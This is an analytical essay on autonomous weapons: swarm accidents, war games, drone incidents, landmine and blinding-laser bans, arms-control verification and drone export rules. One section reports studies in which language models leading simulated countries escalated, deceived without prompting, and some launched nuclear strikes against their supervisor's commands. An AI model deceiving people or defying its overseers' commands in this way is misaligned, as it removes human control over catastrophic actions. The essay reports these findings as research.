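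Burgess Laird wrote for RAND, an American research organisation, that American planners expect autonomous weapons to be far faster and more agile than crewed ones (2020). He did not expect Russia to match these weapons, and thought it would respond by putting more of its effort into other kinds of military power.

Speed makes striking first more attractive only if it helps the attacker more than the defender. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) expected swarms to favour the attacker because they are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and can attack from many directions at once. They also feared that swarms could threaten the submarines and command posts on which nuclear retaliation depends.

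The war in Ukraine suggests that drones favor the defender, at least on land. Scharre told Rodriguez that both armies watch the front so closely with drones that neither can gather troops for an assault unseen, which helps to keep the lines static. People still fly most of those drones by remote control, so swarms could have a different effect. Scharre also warns that, whether swarms favor attack or defense, two rivals could both expect to win because states can count each other's aircraft but cannot compare their swarming software.

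### False alarms between two swarms

Fast weapons could also start a fight by accident. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a crisis, each with a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. One swarm's software might mistake sun glint for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden manoeuvre, and fire. The other swarm, now under real attack, would fire back. Armies can test their own software, but they can't test in advance how it will interact with the enemy's.

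Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swarm raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. If each side keeps 50 swarms near the other's for ten days, the 100 swarms spend a total of 24,000 hours there, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%. If people check every alarm and catch nine in ten of the false ones, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 21%.

Two programs can also drive each other to absurd results even when both work as intended. Altmann and Sauer cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other. If one program copies its rival's price and the other charges 27% more, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. Nobody bought the textbook, and one seller eventually intervened.

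People had time to step in during the Cold War too. Sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident produced false warnings of nuclear attack, but a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and officers used that time to check. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more, so he did not report the warning as an attack.

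The pressure to use a swarm before losing it should be weaker than with a nuclear arsenal, though. Altmann and Sauer themselves expect many of these drones to be cheap and disposable. A military could forbid them to fire until war had begun and accept the loss of some if the enemy struck first. This would be harder if the swarm were protecting an aircraft carrier.

### RAND's game of thinking machines

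RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a war game set in a future East Asia in which China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves.

| Move | What machines did | What followed |
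|---|---|---|
| **Japan and the United States exercise near disputed islands** | Ran the warships' missile defences without human approval | China only watched |
| **China blockades one Japanese port with one destroyer** | An AI directed the move | The Americans saw no point in it, and the blockade failed |
| **China begins unrestricted submarine operations** | AI and drones helped keep civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank |
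| **Japan and the United States hunt the submarines** | Autonomous aircraft joined the search | China shot them down, and the allies sank a crewed submarine |
| **China fires missiles at the allied fleets** | Missile defences responded | The fleets took casualties and withdrew |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next. Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths made it "a different game".

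The foundation writes that China entrusted many battlefield decisions to AI, but it attributes only the blockade directly to an AI's instructions. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. The moves in the game don't clearly show this, because the allies sank the crewed submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. Confusion about the blockade, and China's apparent belief that it could attack uncrewed targets at low risk, seem to have mattered at least as much as speed.

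RAND thought escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces are uncrewed, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. In the game, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the allies' caution left China to decide when to escalate.

A single game is weak evidence, because an outcome that would occur in only one game out of twenty can still happen the first time. Wong and her colleagues also ran no matching game without autonomous systems, so the same players might have ended up in the same missile exchange without them. The machines did not exist, so people had to imagine how they would behave.

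In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran a series of crisis games, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, and randomly varied what players learned about a rival's AI capabilities. This had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. The result is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI is frightening in itself, but the games dealt with AI used throughout a government, not weapons that fire without approval.

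### Language models as national leaders

Replacing the human players in a war game with a computer program makes it possible to run the same crisis many times. In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, lead eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn the models chose from a list of actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences.

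Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five models escalated early on and that the increase was statistically significant. Violent actions were less common than peaceful ones, but most of the models occasionally took them. Even rare violence matters in a long game, because if each country had a 1% chance of attacking on each turn, the chance of at least one attack in 14 turns among eight countries would be 68%.

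These models are long out of date, but newer ones have behaved similarly. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, and found that they took catastrophic actions and engaged in deception without being asked to. Some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

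Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. In a brief on the 2024 experiment, the research institute Stanford HAI noted that the most aggressive model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to shape a model's answers. More recently, Payne set frontier models against each other in nuclear crises and suggested that this training might make them escalate, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American security website.

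In September 2026, another War on the Rocks article proposed a simpler explanation, that models escalate when the game gives them goals that reward escalation. Its game set no goals and let the models write their moves freely, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu. The article acknowledged that each case was run only a few times and that it was unclear which change had mattered.

In war games, models have sometimes been more aggressive than people and sometimes more cautious. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts, and players simulated by models, through a fictional US-China crisis. The players had to choose whether a new AI weapon could fire automatically, and the weapon later misfired. The models broadly behaved like the experts but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. In a Taiwan game from December 2023, described in the National Security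 Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI team was more cautious than a human one. The people playing China responded to each team separately and invaded only when facing the AI. This was only one game, but it suggests that a cautious player can also fail to deter a war.

These war games reveal little about the software inside a weapon. A language model in these games is given a written scenario and produces a decision, drawing on training text that includes many novels and strategy books about war, whereas a gun like Phalanx works from speeds and positions. As with the defence-minister scenarios, the results matter more for staff who ask a chatbot for advice. A general could follow that advice even if every weapon under her command still needed a person's approval.

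### The flash crash of 2010

In real financial markets, machines have reacted to one another faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Federal regulators traced the start to a fund whose program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date. The fund had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster.

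Then the exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in that contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Altmann and Sauer credit "circuit breakers" with preventing something worse. They are right about this short pause, but the market-wide halts were not triggered because prices had not fallen far enough. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, and regulators later introduced halts for individual shares too.

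The pause worked because every order for the contract went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once, so nobody lost by obeying. Two armies have no common authority that can stop them both, and one that stops firing alone leaves itself open to attack. As Scharre told Rodriguez, there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. Armies could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust the other's software to keep to it, as in an assurance game.

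An army can still put a circuit breaker in its own weapons, such as letting a swarm fire 20 shots and then requiring a person's permission for more. This would limit the damage if the first shots were a mistake, but the army would lose some drones while it waited if they were not.

The comparison with markets also exaggerates how long a battle could continue without human decisions. A trading program can place another order at almost no cost, but a drone that has exploded cannot attack again, and the next swarm may be hours away. A "flash war" might end within minutes and leave people to decide whether to send more drones, though by then it could have killed enough people to make restraint difficult. Cyberattacks are less limited by supplies and distance, and Scharre expects automation to move fastest there.

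### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Uncrewed weapons could also make crises safer, because losing a drone kills no crew and so puts less pressure on leaders to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off and said that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. In March 2023, a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and published video of the encounter, but did not retaliate with force.

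Two incidents cannot show what would have happened if the aircraft had carried crews. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) tested this more directly with an experiment. Some groups of players lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft in otherwise similar crises, and the groups that lost a drone tended to retaliate less.

However, a rival may be more willing to shoot at a drone because no one is aboard. In RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft before anyone had died, which led to the sinking of a Chinese submarine. Altmann and Sauer add that leaders who risk no soldiers may send forces into places they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a rival shoots down one crewed aircraft in ten years, with a 30% chance that this leads to war. If it instead shoots down ten drones in that time, each with a 2% chance of war, the total risk is about 18%. If the chance for each drone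 is 5%, the total is about 40%, and war is more likely than with the crewed aircraft.

People flew the drones involved in the incidents over Hormuz and the Black Sea, and people decided how to respond. The incidents are evidence for taking pilots out of aircraft, which is different from letting aircraft fire without a human decision. An autonomous escort that fired on the Russian fighter in response could have killed the fighter's pilot before anyone in Washington knew of the collision.

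Automation can also help decision-makers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation, but said that automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. Better surveillance also makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. Scharre cites the American intelligence that exposed Russia's build-up before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

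### Whether fear of accidents has produced restraint

Fear of accidents has led to more proposals than agreements. The promises the United States and China have made about nuclear launches and AI incidents do not limit drones.

The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a game about collisions between uncrewed aircraft and vessels. Breaking Defense reported that the players found existing air and sea traffic rules inadequate for such craft. They advised the United States and its allies to adopt new safety rules even if China refused to do so or agreed and then broke them. This makes sense if the harm from accidents in the payoff game is large enough. Adopting the rules would also sacrifice little military advantage, since a drone that keeps its distance from a Chinese ship in peacetime loses little of its speed in war.

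Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop the same centre held on preventing escalation between autonomous weapons during a crisis between the two countries. Government and military officials, AI companies and scholars attended, but the workshop placed no obligations on them.

More restraint has come from armies acting alone. Altmann and Sauer think the risk of friendly fire gives every military a reason to keep people involved. Scharre says senior American officers talk of keeping a human in the loop because they doubt the machines are reliable. That doubt could fade as the software improves, even if the danger of two systems reacting to each other remains. In 2016, Robert Work said the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than human reactions, though his worry about rivals' "Terminators" suggests this limit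 might not last.

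## Bans on landmines and blinding lasers

An army that keeps people involved because it fears accidents can change its mind at any time. A treaty should make that harder. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to the bans on lasers designed to blind people (1995) and antipersonnel mines (1997). Most states that joined these bans complied for decades, but they may not have wanted the weapons anyway.

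### What the mine treaty bans

An antipersonnel mine comes close to being an autonomous weapon, because it can explode under whoever steps on it months after a soldier armed it, without anyone approving the attack. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, store or transfer such mines. But the treaty covers only mines that the victim sets off, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*. A soldier who watches the target may still set off a mine by command, so the treaty works much like a requirement for human authorisation.

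Some mines can be set off by either a victim or a watching fighter. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the campaign behind the treaty, describes one made by Hamas's military wing. Someone who saw it in a warehouse could not tell how its owner meant to use it, and the same is true of a drone that can attack with or without human approval. But a mine stays in the ground until someone finds it or steps on it, so violations tend to come to light. Markings on some mines that Russia has used in Ukraine even show that they were made in 2021. A drone that has hit a truck leaves much less evidence of whether anyone approved the attack.

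Physical evidence does not always settle who laid a mine. In July 2025, Thailand said its soldiers had stepped on a mine near the Cambodian border that was newly laid and of a type Thailand does not own. A week later a soldier lost his leg to another mine, and four days of fighting followed. Both countries belong to the mine ban treaty, and Cambodia denied laying the mines.

### Mines before and after 1997

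The table compares the period before the treaty with the last two editions of the Landmine Monitor. The latest figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which announced the new edition in November.

| | Before the treaty | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States that make mines or keep the option** | More than 50 had made them at some point | 12 | 15 |
| **States that appear to be making or developing them** | No comparable count | 4 | 5 |
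| **Members of the treaty** | None | 166 | 162 |
| **Mines that members have destroyed** | None under the treaty | Over 55 million | Over 55 million |
| **Recorded casualties** | Only estimates | 6,279 (in 2024) | 6,929 (in 2025) |

The clearest change is in stockpiles. Of the 162 members, 157 report having no stocks of antipersonnel mines. The number of producers has also fallen a lot, although the figure of more than 50 includes every country known to have made mines, and fewer were making them at any one time. Thirty-six of those past producers had joined the treaty by 2025.

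The treaty deserves less credit for the decline in exports. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and appeared to reverse that policy in late 2024 by sending mines to Ukraine. Iran, which never joined, has recently advertised mines for export.

Casualty totals are a poor test of whether members kept their promises, because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, and by mines laid by states or armed groups outside the treaty. According to Common Dreams, researchers recorded 165,724 casualties between 1999, when the treaty took effect, and the 2025 edition of their report, or about 6,400 a year. Campaigners in the 1990s often cited an estimate of about 26,000 victims a year, whereas the newer figures are counts of individual cases.

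Myanmar and Syria, neither of them a member, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025. Syria's total rose by 587, about 90% of the worldwide increase of 650, as refugees returned to land still full of explosives. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the global increase partly to newly laid mines, particularly in Myanmar, but Myanmar's recorded total fell from 2,029 to 1,891. Both sides in Myanmar's civil war use mines, so new mines explain why its total is so high, but not why the global total rose.

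Improvised mines caused the most casualties in 2024. Armed groups make many of them, and a treaty between states does not bind these groups. Since 1997, at least 70 such groups have promised to stop using mines, but many others still build them. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same problem if militias learned to add target-recognition software to cheap drones.

### The United States outside the treaty

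American policy shows that restraint can work without a treaty but can also end easily. In June 2014, President Obama announced that the United States would no longer make or buy antipersonnel mines, or use them anywhere except on the Korean Peninsula. President Trump lifted those limits in January 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. President Biden restored them in 2022.

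Biden then made an exception for Ukraine in November 2024. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reported that American officials said mines would help slow the Russian advance. On 2 December 2025, Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy. *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* (Daily Herald) quotes the memo in which he called mines a "force multiplier". He asked for a new policy within 90 days that would remove the geographic limits.

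US landmine rules changed with each president, and again during Biden's term. Even under the strictest version, the United States kept mines available in Korea, where it has long planned to defend against a large land invasion, and gave them up where it least expected to need them.

The 2026 survey also reports evidence that American aircraft may have dropped antivehicle mines near populated areas of Iran in March, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Such strikes would fit the looser policy but would be weak evidence about the treaty, which does not cover antivehicle mines.

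### Five countries leave

Until 2025, no country had ever left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then five countries that border Russia gave notice within two months.

| | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estonia** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Said it would acquire them |
| **Latvia** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Wants to develop or acquire them |
| **Lithuania** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Discussing production with Poland and Ukraine |
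| **Finland** | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production starting in 2028 |
| **Poland** | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million, with production starting as early as the end of 2026 |

Poland's order alone would equal about 27% of all the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

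In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that military threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security.

The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen less need for mines. In a January 2024 assessment, the Latvian military advised against leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Its commander said that modern weapons could be more effective, that mines worked poorly against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields day and night would take many soldiers. In December 2024, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish forces had said in 2022 that they did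 not regard mines as a critical capability.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was almost three years old when Estonia made its assessment, so the Russian threat alone does not explain why its government changed course three months later. Doubts about American protection after Trump returned to office in January 2025 may have contributed, though the ministers did not say so. Poland's government cited Ukraine's experience. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replied that nobody had presented data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops there, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026).

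A government can change its policy on mines because it sees a greater risk of invasion, even if its view of how well mines work stays the same. Suppose keeping mines does a country 2 units of harm, counting expense, harm to civilians and damage to its reputation, but would prevent 40 units of harm in an invasion. The country should keep mines only if it thinks the chance of invasion is above 5%. If it put the risk at 1% when it joined the treaty and puts it at 10% now, it has good reason to leave.

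The withdrawals differ from the race in the payoff game, where a state automates because its rival might. A minefield in Finland would slow Russian soldiers whether or not Russia had mines, and it could not cross the border to threaten Russia. The states that withdrew were therefore responding to Russia's army more than to its mines. A ban on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if a member that feared invasion wanted every available weapon, even against an enemy whose drones all had human pilots.

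The treaty did slow the five countries down. They had to wait six months for their withdrawals to take effect, and because they had given up their stockpiles, they now need factories or suppliers. Finland plans to start production almost three years after its announcement. A rival has time to notice and respond to a change that slow, but would get almost no warning of a software change to existing drones.

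### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw from the treaty as its neighbours did, because the treaty does not let members leave while they are at war. In July 2025, Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended.

Ukraine invoked a rule of international law that can release a state from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had joined the treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. ICBL-CMC replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and was meant precisely for war. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty at a Geneva meeting that Ukraine did not attend.

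Ukraine used mines despite the members' strong legal position. In April 2025, it officially reported that it did not produce any. By then, Ukrainian volunteers were raising money online to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers for drones to drop. They said these mines had no self-destruct mechanism, so any that failed to explode could remain dangerous after the war. Human Rights Watch now says Ukraine itself has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines.

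Ukraine's breach of the treaty also began long before the invasion. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its old stockpile and never finished, so it still had many mines when the war led it to start using them again.

The landmine ban's rule against leaving during a war may have unintentionally encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early. If a member goes to war before its six months' notice is up, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends, so a country that fears an attack has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. A treaty on autonomous weapons would involve a similar trade-off. Letting members leave easily would weaken their commitment, but barring them from leaving during a war could prompt those who fear an attack to leave sooner.

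### The ban on blinding lasers

States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. In October 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It bans using or transferring these weapons, and it covers injuries to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses.

In 1995, the Chinese state company Norinco was offering a laser weapon called the ZM-87 that could injure eyes at a distance of kilometres, and the US Army had been developing a portable one. Shortly before the talks on banning such weapons concluded, the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed to blind, and the Army cancelled its programme.

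The protocol still allows armies most of the uses they wanted from lasers, including measuring distances, guiding bombs, damaging the sensors on enemy vehicles and temporarily dazzling people. An army does not necessarily break the rule if one of these uses blinds a soldier as a side effect, but it must take feasible precautions against permanent blindness.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because it shows that governments can act before a weapon spreads. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed in a 2015 article, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that bans tend to succeed when a weapon has little military use and armies have other ways to do the same job. Blinding lasers fit that description, since an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes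 can usually shoot him. Autonomous weapons offer speed, numbers and resistance to jamming, which are harder to get in other ways.

Her argument is convincing against a complete ban but weaker against a narrow one. The 1995 protocol succeeded partly because it banned only one use of lasers, and states could likewise ban only some uses of autonomy. They could, for instance, forbid autonomous weapons that target people while allowing guns like Phalanx. But the 1995 negotiators could separate blinding from the other uses of lasers without giving up much military value. An army fighting enemy infantry might see much less difference between a drone that targets soldiers and one that targets their trucks.

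### Whether treaties restrain states or sort them

The blinding-laser ban illustrates the selection problem: states tend to join treaties against things they did not want to do. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no use for a weapon and the other 20 want it. If only the 80 sign a ban, no member will use the weapon and many non-members will, so the treaty will look very effective even though it didn't change what anyone did.

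Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty partly fits this pattern. The countries outside it include Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas, many of which have hostile neighbours or disputed land borders. In 2024, India, Pakistan and South Korea told the United Nations that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs.

However, selection alone does not easily explain why members destroyed 55 million mines. A country that had no use for its mines could have kept them in storage in case it needed them later. Destroying them cost money and made the decision slower to reverse, as Poland is now finding. Still, some governments may have destroyed old mines they would have had to replace or dispose of anyway.

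Political scientists have tried to separate the two effects statistically. A well-known dispute concerned international payments rather than weapons. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) studied International Monetary Fund members over about three decades. Some had accepted a legal duty, under Article VIII of the Fund's rules, not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons found that these governments were less likely to impose such restrictions than those that had not accepted the duty, and concluded that the legal commitment restrained them.

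Jana von Stein (2005) reanalysed the evidence in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* She pointed out that the Fund encouraged governments to accept the duty when they already seemed able to keep it. Most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared when she modelled the decision to sign and later behaviour together, allowing for hidden causes that might affect both, such as a government's commitment to open trade.

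Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, and still found that signing made a difference. Matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured, so an unmeasured preference for open trade could still distort the result. Von Stein's method can allow for unmeasured causes, but only by making assumptions about how they work.

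In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, made countries less likely to try. To account for selection, they used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments. They compared members and non-members year by year, adjusting for that willingness, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

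This is the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty can restrain its members. But it may not apply to autonomous weapons, because a ban on them might lack the nuclear treaty's advantages. International inspectors check nuclear materials, which are hard to make and leave physical traces, and great powers have put heavy pressure on countries that tried to build a bomb. A country's record of joining other treaties is also a poor guide to its secret military plans.

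The mine withdrawals show how members behaved after their circumstances changed. The Landmine Monitor reported no use of antipersonnel mines by any of the five between Russia's 2022 invasion and their withdrawal. They announced their plans, obtained parliamentary approval and waited out the notice period. Their careful exit suggests that the treaty constrained them and was not merely a list of countries with no interest in mines. But none of the five was under attack. Ukraine was, and it broke the treaty's rules while still bound by them.

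### When inspection is dangerous

States that want a ban may still fail to agree on how to check compliance. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They asked why arms control agreements are very uncommon even though weapons are expensive and two rivals should both gain by agreeing to buy fewer of them and settling their disputes on the terms an arms race would have led to anyway.

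In their explanation, each side could promise restraint and secretly keep arming, so each needs a way to check on the other. But inspectors who can confirm how many weapons a country has may also learn where it keeps them, how good they are and how to destroy them. A rival that learned this could attack more successfully or make harsher demands. A country may therefore refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat.

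An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to prove compliance but too little to help an attacker. Suppose a country has missiles at ten secret sites. Its rival needs to visit at least six to be confident that the country is complying, but could win a surprise attack if it knew where five were, so no number of visits satisfies both sides. If the missiles were harder to destroy, and the rival had to know eight locations to win, six or seven visits would be enough to prove compliance without making an attack attractive.

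Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's fears had some basis. In 1999, shortly after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

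Checking compliance with the landmine ban rarely requires access to military secrets. Members report their own stocks, and campaigners look for victims and newly laid mines. Confirming that a country has no mines also does not show an enemy where its missiles are.

Targeting software is close to the worst case for inspection, because the code that inspectors would need to see could also show which shapes and heat patterns a drone recognises. An enemy could then design decoys or camouflage to fool it. Drones that run the same software share the same weaknesses, so inspecting one could expose them all, whereas finding one missile site exposes only that site.

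A more limited inspection might work. Armies could separate the software that handles approval from the software that recognises targets, and show inspectors only the first. Or each drone could keep a sealed record of who approved each attack, which inspectors would read after a battle, when it would reveal less about future operations. But inspectors would have to trust that the approval software actually controlled the weapon and that no drones flew without the recorder, and rivals suspicious enough to need inspections might not accept either assurance.

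### Which bans have lasted

Some limits on weapons have survived without formal inspection, while others failed within weeks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth surveyed attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present. They sorted the conditions for success into those that affect whether states want a limit and those that affect whether they can make it work.

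States are more likely to want a limit if they see the weapon as horrible or destabilising and think it has little military value. The church's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians had little effect because crossbows were too useful. A limit is more workable if the line between allowed and forbidden conduct is clear, if states can see whether others are keeping to it, and if only a few countries have to agree.

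Rules about how to use a weapon can be especially fragile. In 1936, the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before putting the crew and passengers in a safe place. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the passenger liner Athenia without warning, and before long several navies were ignoring the rule. A rule that drones must wait for human approval before attacking could come under the same pressure if drones were often lost because they waited.

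Germany used poison gas on a large scale in 1915 despite an earlier international agreement against gas shells, but the main European armies did not use it against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. This worked like an assurance game, because each side had gas and expected the other to retaliate, and any soldier could tell when an enemy had used it.

The conditions that Scharre and Lamberth identified favour mines and blinding lasers over autonomous weapons almost throughout.

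| Condition | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low military value** | For many states, until recently | Yes | No, especially against missiles and jamming |
| **Seen as horrible** | Yes, because of civilian victims | Yes | By many people, but few have seen their effects |
| **Clear line** | Whether the victim sets it off | Whether the maker designed it to blind | Whether a person approved the attack |
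| **Visible violations** | Often, from mines and victims | Sometimes, from injuries | Rarely |
| **Few countries needed** | Yes, for states that could do without mines | Yes, since few made them | Perhaps, if the leading makers agreed |

A treaty requiring a person to approve each attack could set as clear a rule for autonomous weapons as the one for mines, but violations would be hard to detect. Soldiers in 1940 would have known at once if the enemy was using gas, while soldiers attacked by a drone cannot tell whether a person approved the attack. Their side may assume that no one did and stop requiring human approval for its own drone attacks, even if the enemy has complied with the treaty.

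## Export limits on armed drones

An export limit needs agreement only from the countries that can make a weapon, which may be few at first, while a ban such as the one on mines or blinding lasers works only if the countries that might use the weapon agree to it. For most of the 2010s, the United States sold large armed drones to almost no one. These drones are flown by remote control and are not autonomous, but the US restraint is the closest test of whether a leading maker can slow the spread of an uncrewed weapon when other makers are free to sell their own.

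### Why missile rules covered drones

The American refusals were based largely on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement from 1987 that now has 35 member states. It is meant to limit the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025). Members apply the rules through their own export controls and can change the list of controlled items only by consensus (Arms Control Association, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*).

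The strictest rules cover Category I, which includes any rocket or uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, but may approve them on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. They must not export factories for making Category I systems. Category II covers less sensitive items and leaves governments more discretion.

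Drones fell under these rules because most drones in 1987 resembled missiles more than aircraft. They flew one way, as targets for testing missiles, or made very short reconnaissance flights. A modern drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper flies for hours, fires its weapons and lands again. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, so the United States could sell Saudi Arabia fighter jets but was supposed to refuse to sell it a slower drone that carries fewer weapons.

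### Who bought elsewhere

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020, republished by Majalla), another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019, 11 of which bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France. China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it says that it follows the regime's guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits.

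Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the clearest case of buyers who went elsewhere. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site relaying a tally by Forbes, reports that they turned to China because the United States would not sell to them, and later to Turkey. The table combines DroneXL's figures with those in *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list kept by Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns against armed drones. The Turkish company Baykar makes both the TB2, Turkey's most widely exported armed drone, and the larger Akinci.

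| | First armed drones | Later orders from Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | Up to seven from China, ordered in 2014 | Akincis, number undisclosed, in 2023 |
| **UAE** | Chinese, acquired in 2015 | Reportedly 120 TB2s, and at least two Akincis |
| **Qatar** | Six TB2s from Turkey, ordered in 2018 | None known |
| **Kuwait** | Reportedly 18 TB2s from Turkey, ordered in 2023 | None known |

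Turkey soon overtook China as a supplier of armed drones. Of the 11 countries that first obtained armed drones between 2013 and 2018, nine bought them from China, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022). Of the 11 that first obtained them in the next three years, six bought from Turkey and three from China. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%.

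Israel sold drones to 39 countries between 2001 and 2023, more than either China or Turkey, but many of those drones were for surveillance. It has supplied Germany with drones that can carry weapons. Iran has had far fewer customers. Its larger armed drones have appeared in Ethiopia and Sudan, and Russia reportedly received 18 of them in 2022.

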